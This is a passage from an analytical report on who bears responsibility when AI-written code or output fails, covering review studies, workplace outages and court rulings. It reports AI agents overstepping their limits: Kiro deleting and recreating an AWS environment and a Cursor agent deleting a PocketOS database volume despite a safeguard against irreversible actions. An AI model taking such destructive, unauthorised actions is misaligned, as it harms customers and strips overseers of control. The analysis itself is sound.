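Studies also disagree about whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. Agarwal and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues found individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. This is compatible with the fall in unreviewed changes. Suppose people once reviewed 50 of every 100 agent-written changes and commented on half of those, and now review 86 and comment on a quarter. The share with no review has dropped from 50% to 14%, but the number that receive a comment has also dropped, from 25 to about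 22. A company that tracked only the share with no review would think its oversight had improved.

Reviewers may leave fewer comments because the code is better and needs less review, or because they have relaxed too much, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently did. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many defects were in the code and how many the reviewers missed, but counts of approvals and comments don't measure either.

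### Whether the agent's operator counts as a reviewer

The operator, the person who starts the agent and tells it what to do, often reads the result before merging it, and researchers have to decide whether to count this as a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that only the operator examined the code in 40.1% of agent-written changes, while only the author examined it in 21.5% of human-written changes.

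The choice can reverse a finding. The middle row of the table below uses those two figures, rounded, and the other rows are invented to complete the example.

| Who examined the change | Per 100 agent-written | Per 100 human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 45 | 64 |
| Only the operator or author | 40 | 22 |
| Nobody | 15 | 14 |

Agarwal and colleagues report that agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the person operating the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. They say both definitions are defensible. People reviewed 85 of the agent-written changes if the operator counts as a reviewer, but 45 if the operator counts as the author. The figure for human-written changes is 64, which excludes authors rereading their own code.

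The argument for counting operators as reviewers is that they didn't write the code, so they may notice things its author would overlook. But an operator who forgot to mention slow banks in the instructions will probably forget to check for them in the result. The operator also wants the work finished. Manji notes that GitHub takes the stricter view with its own coding agent and doesn't count the requester's approval towards the required number.

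I think the stricter count is better for catching defects, since a second person is there to catch what the first one misunderstood. Blame is a separate matter. An operator who chose to use the agent, decided how long to check its work and then merged it had more control than the payments engineer, and has less reason to complain if colleagues blame them.

Agarwal and colleagues found their figures unstable, so they turned to explanations. With help from language models, they sorted 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and used them to build a map of 67 proposed relationships between factors such as workload, skill and thoroughness. They conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. This would put much of the responsibility on whoever sets the quota, although the evidence comes from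 practitioners' public arguments and the map still needs testing.

### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries to learn how reviewers decide. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about changes by human developers and changes generated mainly by AI.

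| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 53% | 16% |
| Usually ready to approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Usually ready to approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Would block a change if they couldn't verify part of it in time | 19% | 44% |
| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 20% | 6% |
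| Would stop reviewing because ownership was unclear | 15% | 29% |

The fourth row is close to the payments engineer's position, and 44% of these reviewers say they would block an AI-written change in that situation. But they were not answering under a quota. The researchers found many of them through open-source projects, where a reviewer can often leave a change waiting without justifying it to a manager.

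Reviewers also wanted someone behind the change who understood it. For AI-written code, 58% said that the expertise of the person prompting the AI affected their trust, while 32% said the same of the tool's reputation. When Rahman and colleagues asked what information would help most at the start of a review, 34% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written changes, compared with 16% for human-written ones. A named maintenance owner was about equally popular for both (13% and 14%). Naming a person on a pull request may be of little use to a reviewer unless that person can answer questions about it.

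The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could tell the researchers were looking for a difference. The AI-written changes respondents pictured may also have been larger or riskier. Even so, more than a third reported at least as much initial trust in AI-written changes as in human-written ones, and the technical reasons for stopping a review, such as missing tests, were about the same for both.

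### Who pays for the checking

In the same survey, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 78% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the rise moderate or significant. One respondent objected to a contributor who "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Another felt such contributors treated the reviewer as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

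This problem arises before anything fails. In the review model, the person who decides how long to review a change also spends that time. But someone who sends a generated change to another person's project saves time, leaves the review to others, and usually doesn't bear the consequences of a defect that gets through. They therefore have little reason to explain or test the change first. Rahman and colleagues call the work this leaves for others "reviewability debt".

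Passing automated tests doesn't remove the need for an explanation. The survey asked whether people would accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its tests. For a restructuring that supposedly left the program's behaviour the same, 52% would probably accept it from a human and 20% from an AI. Tests can't easily confirm that behaviour is unchanged, because they cover only what someone thought to test. The gap was much smaller for security-sensitive code, which few people would accept from either a human (8%) or an AI (5%).

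Reviewers have found ways to push the extra work back to contributors. About 65% said they postpone or skip AI-written changes with vague, generic descriptions, and 51% said they do the same with very large changes that haven't been split up. Only 19% said they apply the same entry conditions to everyone. Some suggested limiting how many AI-written changes a contributor may have open at once. This would fit the volume of work to the time available for checking it, which is the opposite of what the payments manager's quota does.

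Some projects are writing such conditions into their rules. Hora and Robbes, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. This protection also makes it harder for outsiders to contribute. Afroz and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, estimate that projects merge work from one-time contributors at a rate 18% lower than they otherwise would have.

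An employee has fewer of these defences than an open-source maintainer, who can close a bad pull request and owes its author little. If the payments engineer postpones everything that is vaguely described, she misses her quota.

### Felt ownership and accepted responsibility

Most developers say that people are responsible. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* surveyed 100 developers at the software firms SAP, JetBrains and Gradle, the telecoms company Ericsson, and a large European bank. Three of its authors work for SAP, Ericsson and JetBrains. In the survey, 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Several thought that, for legal reasons, a person would have to stay responsible.

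Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, first studied the published accounts of four early users of coding agents in 2025. The agents worked only in supporting roles, and accountability rested firmly with people. The researchers then surveyed practitioners in 2026 and found that agents had become much more involved in the work, but developers still held people accountable.

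Saying that a human is responsible doesn't specify which one. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of teams that build software by describing it to an AI in plain language, participants attributed ownership more to whoever defined the intent and guided the process than to whoever carried out the work. By that standard, the person who asked for the change in the payments case would own it, and the engineer who approved it would have a weaker claim to the credit and perhaps less of the blame.

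People can also hold a tool responsible without excusing themselves. IBM studied users of its own coding assistant in *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), and asked who should keep copyrighted material out of their code. Of the respondents, 89% said that they had a responsibility to do so, and 96% said that the tool had one. The answers didn't have to add up to 100%, unlike the sliders in the bank experiments. But a tool can't pay damages, and the answers don't show whether people meant that IBM should. IBM also had an interest in how people saw its product.

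Using AI weakens people's sense that their work is their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted to be theirs, compared with 81% for students without AI. Half of the students without AI claimed sole authorship, but only 2 of the 29 who used ChatGPT did.

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), a study of 30 people, found that the more the AI contributed, the less people felt that the code belonged to them and the more they attributed it to the AI. Their willingness to accept accountability for software in live use stayed comparatively stable, according to a summary in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), though a modest fall would be hard to detect with so few people. If the result holds, it helps explain how an engineer can sincerely accept responsibility for code that she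 neither wrote nor feels attached to.

That may be convenient for the developer's employer. But a developer who feels less ownership of the code may also take less pride in it, and so be less careful with it. Her willingness to answer for the code doesn't replace that pride or give her more time to read the code.

### Where statements and records disagree

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but there is no clear sign of this in the review logs. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes about equally often, and Yu and colleagues found that reviewers became more lenient over time. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, labelling code as human- or AI-written had no clear effect on which revisions 385 developers accepted. But Rahman and colleagues also report a study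 of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code.

The findings may conflict partly because logs don't record every review decision. A strict reviewer who sees a vague AI-written change and decides not to spend time on it leaves no comment, which in the figures from Duma and colleagues looks the same as a project where nobody checks anything. Merged changes are less ambiguous because somebody accepted the code. This is one reason to give more weight to the merged changes that Agarwal and colleagues counted, which suggest that people were careless with agents' code in 2025 and have since become less so.

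Sometimes a reviewer's statement is more accurate than the log. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones. The changes were merged into the main code through the lead's account with the figure still not fixed. If the figure had later misled a lender, the log would have been evidence against the engineer, who had spotted the problem and written it down. Manji now advises reviewers to put conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

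The claim that a human is always accountable is harder to test. It is true of the 71 merges in the sense that the technical lead would have to answer for them, but the lead couldn't fully explain them. Developers may be describing a rule about who ought to answer, which can hold even when nobody remembers approving the work.

Asking reviewers about particular approvals soon afterwards, and comparing their answers with the log, would settle more than either source does alone. Manji suggests something similar, a periodic check on what reviewers read and what they take on trust. The comparison still wouldn't show whether people attribute code in the same way after it fails, a question Camargo raises about the research on ownership. Most of the people in these surveys were accepting responsibility in general, when doing so had no consequences for them.

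## Workplace failures and who bore the consequences

People risk more by accepting responsibility after a real failure, when it can mean losing a job or refunding a client. Since 2025, several failures involving AI have become public in enough detail to show who chose the tool, whom the organisation blamed and who bore the consequences. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees or from companies defending themselves. The most detailed accounts are of two episodes at Amazon, which disputes the press reports of both.

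### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a coding agent called Kiro, which Amazon's own engineers also use. In November 2025 two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed a memo making Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool. They said Amazon would keep supporting the tools engineers already used but didn't plan to support more from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

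In mid-December, engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a system behind AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. The employee called this and an earlier outage "small but entirely foreseeable", according to GeekWire.

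After the story appeared in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also stressed that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, in mainland China, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

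These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. They differ on whether the cause was Kiro's broad permissions or its choice of such a drastic repair. Either narrower permissions or a gentler repair would have prevented the damage. Amazon has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions, because it sells Kiro. It may also be right to, since access controls are the usual protection against any kind of mistaken deletion.

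The term "user error" does not identify which user made the error. Somebody gave the engineer those permissions, and Amazon has not said it was the engineer. The company also went beyond correcting one person's mistake by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use. Apparently an engineer could previously give an agent that access without a colleague's agreement. Neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's account mentions any penalty for the engineer.

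Amazon called a Financial Times report of a second incident involving AI at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the newspaper may have had the wrong division.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In the first week of March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents. Press reports based on internal documents describe two of them in some detail. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible, according to NDTV. On 5 March, shoppers lost access to checkout, account information and prices for about six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. According to the documents, the cause of this outage was a change that somebody released without formal documentation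 and approval.

Treadwell, who ran the technology behind Amazon's retail site, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The company's later public statements differ from what he and his colleagues wrote for the meeting.

| Subject | Internal documents, as reported by the press | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | An early version of the briefing linked "GenAI-assisted changes" to a trend of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
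| Safeguards | Best practices for generative AI were "not yet fully established" | Its systems let a user error have too broad an impact |
| Approval | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | It introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| The meeting | A "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly review |

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed a line about AI-assisted changes from a document before a meeting at Amazon, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. Managers may have wanted to protect a product they were promoting, or someone may have checked the claim and found it weak. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its initial assertions.

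The company says the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. AI-written code may well have played no part, since a person acted on the advice. But calling the result an engineering team's error hides the AI tool's role in supplying that advice. The engineer's position resembles that of the radiologists in the mock-juror experiments, except that here the AI tool was wrong and the engineer agreed with it.

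Amazon's defence is stronger on the larger outage. If the 2 March incident was the only one that involved an AI tool, then AI was not involved in about 98% of the lost orders reported for the two days. In the larger outage, somebody had skipped an existing approval procedure, and a ban on AI-written code would not have prevented that.

Amazon then imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to document it in an internal tool, and an automated system checked it against the company's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). This denial is consistent with the reset, which applied to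 important systems whether or not anyone had used AI. But it conflicts with the briefing note that the Financial Times quoted, unless Treadwell's rule was narrower than it sounded or the company dropped it.

Tying the rule to the system makes sense, because the damage from a bad change depends on which system it goes into and hardly on who or what wrote it. A second reviewer can also help considerably. In the review model, two independent ten-minute reviews would let through 37% of defects, compared with 61% for one, but a second review done only as a formality would add little. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, many of them middle managers. The public reports don't show whether the cuts left teams short of reviewers.

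### The engineer's choice and the firm's pressure

In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (2026), Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes a newsletter for engineers, thinks whoever let the tool run is responsible for such outages. He compares an agent to a text editor. If he deletes two lines of code, releases the result and crashes a server, he is at fault, not the editor. In his view, an engineer who runs an agent without guardrails is likewise responsible for what it does. This fits Amazon's long-standing norm for its teams, "you build it, you own it", which All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) applies to the company's work on AI agents.

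The comparison with a text editor is imperfect because Kiro, unlike an editor, selected what to delete. Orosz concedes that agents can cause damage in ways developers learn to expect only from bad experience. Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy is a closer comparison. By the same reasoning, the engineer would be responsible if she should have known that an agent with broad permissions might delete something important.

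Orosz also gives the best argument against his own view. He says companies like Amazon push engineers to use agents for as much work as possible, which naturally leads to overuse. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* relays reports from February 2026 that Amazon tracked AI use and included it in personnel evaluations. By May the company had apparently told staff that their token use, a measure of how much text an AI system processes, would not affect their performance reviews. Several employees still worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also had a leaderboard ranking employees by AI use, which it later closed. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on it after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

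How much this excuses an engineer depends on what the company pushed for. An engineer can meet a weekly usage target while leaving Kiro's authorisation prompts on, and in none of the accounts of the December interruption did a manager order anyone to let the agent work unattended. So the pressure does not remove the engineer's responsibility for letting it do so.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this when a company measures how much people use a tool but not how carefully they use it. Each engineer may be held responsible for a particular change, but the executives who set the target for AI use should be held responsible for a foreseeable decline in checking across thousands of changes.

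Amazon's senior engineers have since accepted part of this criticism. In October 2026 they sent the company's developers a memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called measures such as token usage and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity. They preferred to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but admitted that these arrive late and are hard to measure. They also argued that the flawed measures correlate well with the results that matter, and they continued to press developers to use AI, urging anyone who had not started to do so as soon as possible.

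The argument about pressure hardly applies when one person makes all the choices. Nolan describes how the developer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. AWS support helped him restore it. Grigorev had chosen the agent and let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, and he wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied" on it. He was right to blame himself, because the site was his and no manager had set his pace.

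### A dismissal and the rules for discipline

In February 2026 an Indian AI start-up dismissed a developer who had released AI-generated code that brought down a production system. The start-up had strongly encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools, and the developer had used one to meet tight deadlines. The code contained bugs and was harder to debug. These details come from an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, which also lists insufficient oversight among the causes.

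On these facts, the developer looks like a moral crumple zone, because the employer influenced both the tool and the pace but the developer lost the job. However, the OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and identifies neither the firm nor the developer. It does not give the employer's side, so the developer may have ignored a warning or skipped a required test. It also does not mention any change to the deadlines or the review process. If the start-up changed neither, the next developer would face the same temptation to release unchecked code.

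In Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, advises employers to treat AI as an ordinary work tool. She says they should first provide approved tools, training and a policy on human review. After an error, they should investigate whether the employee knew the policy, followed it and used judgment. She distinguishes someone who checked the output but missed a mistake from someone who pasted it unread into a message to a client. Lapointe opposes rules under which a particular mistake automatically leads to suspension or dismissal, and she cautions against equating "being blamed" with unfair discipline.

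Lapointe's test is sensible as far as it goes and would protect many careful employees, but it covers only what they did with the time available, not who decided how much time they had. A policy that staff cannot follow at the required pace mainly protects the employer. The payments engineer could fail the test unless the investigator also asked whether anyone could have followed the policy and met the quota.

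The same article reports an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources (HR). Of the employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the HR heads thought many employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. Where the HR head shared responsibility for deciding which decisions people should lead, 76% of employees felt safe questioning AI recommendations, compared with 43% where the HR head only advised. Firms that involve HR may also differ in other ways, such as treating staff better generally. The employees who said they take the blame were describing how they feel, and some may have been at fault, so their answers don't show how often employees are disciplined, or disciplined unfairly.

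### Three candidates for blame at PocketOS

A firm can also be unsure which other firm to blame. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a database volume, which took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, said at first that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later (Mallett 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

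Crane could blame Cursor's maker, because the agent had ignored a safeguard against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. He could also blame the company hosting the database, whose systems carried out the deletion at the agent's command. The rental businesses could blame Crane, whose company, PocketOS, had chosen the agent and connected it to systems that gave it access to their data. Crane fairly criticized the entire industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for them, but PocketOS was one of the firms doing this.

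The law may eventually divide the cost in such cases. In the meantime, PocketOS's customers lost access to their records over a weekend, though they had chosen neither the agent nor the host, and PocketOS had to explain the outage to them. Mallett's account mentions no compensation from Cursor or the host, and no new rule at any of the three companies.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apology. When Crane asked why it had acted, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. The apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible confession on request. It also draws attention to the agent, the only participant that can't lose anything. The introduction to Mallett's article also wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Anthropic supplied the underlying model, but another company built the agent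 and its safeguards, so readers who missed the difference would have blamed the wrong vendor.

### A refund from Deloitte

Deloitte Australia itself bore at least part of the consequences of a faulty report. The Australian government's employment department had hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises welfare recipients, and published the 237-page report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

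Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported that October. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a generative AI system. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not answer when the news agency asked whether AI had produced the errors.

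Deloitte chose the tool and the checks and then lost money and reputation, so the loss fell at least partly on the organisation that could have prevented it. A client with a contract is well placed to make the firm bear the loss, because it deals with the firm and doesn't need to find out which consultant failed to check a footnote. Deloitte named no employee as the cause, though someone may still have taken the blame internally. The refund was only partial, and Deloitte would have kept the whole fee if Rudge, an unpaid outsider, hadn't checked the references.

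### When people suspect AI without evidence

Observers can also make the reverse mistake of blaming AI for a failure it didn't cause. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online went down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users. The next day, a router fault at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. United Airlines and the National Security Agency had network failures within days (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

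Many people suspected hackers, and Microsoft evidently expected them to suspect AI as well. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* reproduces the company's 13 November statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft had not yet finished its review, but at that point it blamed an earlier network upgrade.

When a company that sells AI agents denies early on that AI was at fault, the denial is weak evidence on its own. In 2023 Microsoft blamed "human error" for a travel article that recommended visiting the Ottawa Food Bank on an empty stomach. It said that "algorithmic techniques with human review" had produced the article, not an AI system. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* argued that a firm could blame an anonymous reviewer like this to protect its technology, and cited Elish's concept of crumple zones.

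The November denial has better support. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, Microsoft traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Together these overloaded the servers and exposed the defect. This specific mechanism explains the failure without an AI agent, and nobody has produced evidence that one was involved.

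Woodruff (2026) writes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that a July fix to those servers introduced the defect. Woodruff accepts that agents were not involved and adds that people wrote and reviewed all the failed software in the old way. That claim goes further than Microsoft's denial, which addressed the cause of the outage but not whether an AI tool had helped write the July fix.

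AI may have contributed indirectly to the wider run of outages. Frontier models have recently found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so companies have to release patches faster and with less preparation. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said authorities believed that patching on a "much larger scale" explained the disruptions. Even if that is right, a company still decides how quickly to release a patch and how well to test it.

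Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, makes a similar point about an AWS outage in October 2025. The published cause was a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which processes finish) in software that automatically manages internet addresses. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss what made the outage possible. Blaming AI can also let a manager avoid some questions. If the payments company concluded that "the AI did it", it might replace the agent and keep the quota, even though a tired human programmer could have written the same faulty retry.

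### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who chose the tool and pace | Named cause | Who lost what | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | Executives promoted Kiro; engineers let it act | Amazon: user error and access controls | Some customers lost a cost service for 13 hours | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Executives promoted AI tools; one incident involved one | Amazon: user error that its systems allowed to spread | Shoppers lost access; Amazon lost millions of orders | Two reviewers and more checks on about 335 systems for 90 days |
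| Grigorev's website | Grigorev | Grigorev: his own over-reliance | Grigorev, temporarily, his site and data | He urged others to add safeguards |
| Indian start-up, February 2026 | Firm encouraged AI; developer used it under tight deadlines | AI-generated code that the developer released | Developer lost a job; firm had an outage | Not reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS | Founder: unsafe agent integrations across the industry | Rental firms lost access to records | Not reported |
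| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Deloitte | Deloitte: incorrect references | Deloitte lost part of its fee | Corrected report disclosed the use of AI |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | No AI agent involved | Microsoft: a hidden Windows defect | Users lost email for nearly a day | Gradual restoration, then a public report |

These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often employees take the blame unfairly, because they became public only when a large service stopped, an employee talked to a journalist, a founder complained or a stranger read the footnotes. When an engineer catches a bad change before release, it doesn't make the news. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed his company's database. Nobody released the code, so there was no outage to blame on anyone.

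Fair outcomes are just as likely to go unreported. A manager who discovers that his quota caused a failure, lowers it and does not punish the engineer has no reason to tell a newspaper. That would make published cases look worse than ordinary practice. But published cases can also look better than ordinary practice, because they also leave out workers who lose a bonus over a small error or sign a confidentiality agreement on leaving.

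Companies' own incident records would make a better sample. Amazon says it uses a process called Correction of Error to review incidents regardless of their effect on customers. Researchers with access to such records could count how often a review changed a deadline, a permission or a target, and how often it only added another approval.

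## Court rulings and statutes on liability for AI output

A company decides whom to discipline after a failure, but a customer who has lost money can ask a court to decide who pays. In the best-known rulings so far, judges have refused to let an organisation or a professional pass responsibility to the AI. Those rulings concern false statements by chatbots and search engines, and court papers with invented citations. None concerns faulty code, so how they would apply to the payments case is partly guesswork.

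### Three routes to compensation

The customers whom the company charged twice can normally get the second payment back under their contract or the rules on payments, whatever role AI played, because the company had no right to the money. It is harder to say who owes them for further losses, such as overdraft fees, and whether anyone besides the company has to contribute. The details vary by country, but there are three main routes.

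*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Under a well-known American test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, it is negligent to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the review model, extending the check from ten minutes to 64 costs about $109 of engineers' time and prevents about $567 of expected loss. On those figures, setting the quota was careless, and the engineer can say that she used all the time it allowed. A negligence claim therefore gives the customers' lawyer a reason to ask about the quota, which her colleagues may never ask about. If delay really cost the company $30 a minute, the longer check would cost over $1,600 and the quota would pass the test.

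The customers also have to show that the loss was foreseeable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate the outcomes these systems produce. That matters less here because double charging is a familiar fault. A bigger obstacle is that courts in many countries don't compensate purely financial losses through negligence unless the parties have a special relationship, so the customers might have to claim their overdraft fees under the contract instead.

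*Employer's liability*, which lawyers call vicarious liability, makes an employer pay for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The engineer and the manager are both employees, so the company pays if either was careless, and it matters little to the customers which one it was. The AI agent isn't legally an employee, however, so the company isn't liable on this basis if both people took reasonable care.

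*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the injured party can't prove carelessness. Customers would most naturally sue the vendor of the coding agent, but they would have to show that the agent itself was defective, when all they used was software that the agent wrote and the company approved. Occasional bad code may not be enough to show this if the vendor told its clients to check everything. Product liability also mostly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost money.

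| Route | What the customers must show | Who would pay | Main obstacle in the payments case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | Whoever was careless, in practice the company | The loss is purely financial |
| Employer's liability | A worker's wrongful act on the job | The company | The agent is not a worker |
| Product liability | A defect that caused a type of harm the law covers | Probably the vendor | Lost money is usually not covered |

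If the bug in the last row had instead made an insulin pump deliver a dose twice, an injured patient could claim compensation from the pump's manufacturer without showing that anyone there had been careless.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew at full price and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

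Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

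Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, one of the situations in which negligence covers financial loss. In theory, the airline lost because it had been careless. But Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers saw no test results or error rates. He seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer, which is close to imposing liability without fault. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better, though this decision doesn't settle the point. The US law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision is not binding in the United States and arose from a simple consumer dispute.

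### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two local publishers (LG München I, 2026).

When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes, apparently confusing the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher. When the publishers complained by email on 2 February, Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

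| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| A search engine only displays other people's information | The overview used its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages made |
| It has to act only after notice of an obvious violation | Google could compare an overview with its sources by itself, and did not do so even after the complaints |
| Users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly | The chance to check a statement does not excuse it, and nothing in the overview warned readers that it might be unreliable |
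| Liability would endanger the use of AI in search | People can search without overviews, and Google gave no evidence for the claim |

The court added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to check every link. A similar argument could be made against any deployer that benefits from speed and then says others should have checked the work.

The court also reasoned that if Google were not liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims. This resembles the philosophers' responsibility gap. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists it among the judgment's three main grounds. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Under the German rule that the court applied, a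 person who causes an interference has to stop it whether or not they were at fault, so the rule applies even if influence falls short of control, as Matthias would argue.

For the same reason, the ruling doesn't establish that Google owes anyone damages. It is a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court rejected part of the publishers' request. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

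### Lawyers who filed invented citations

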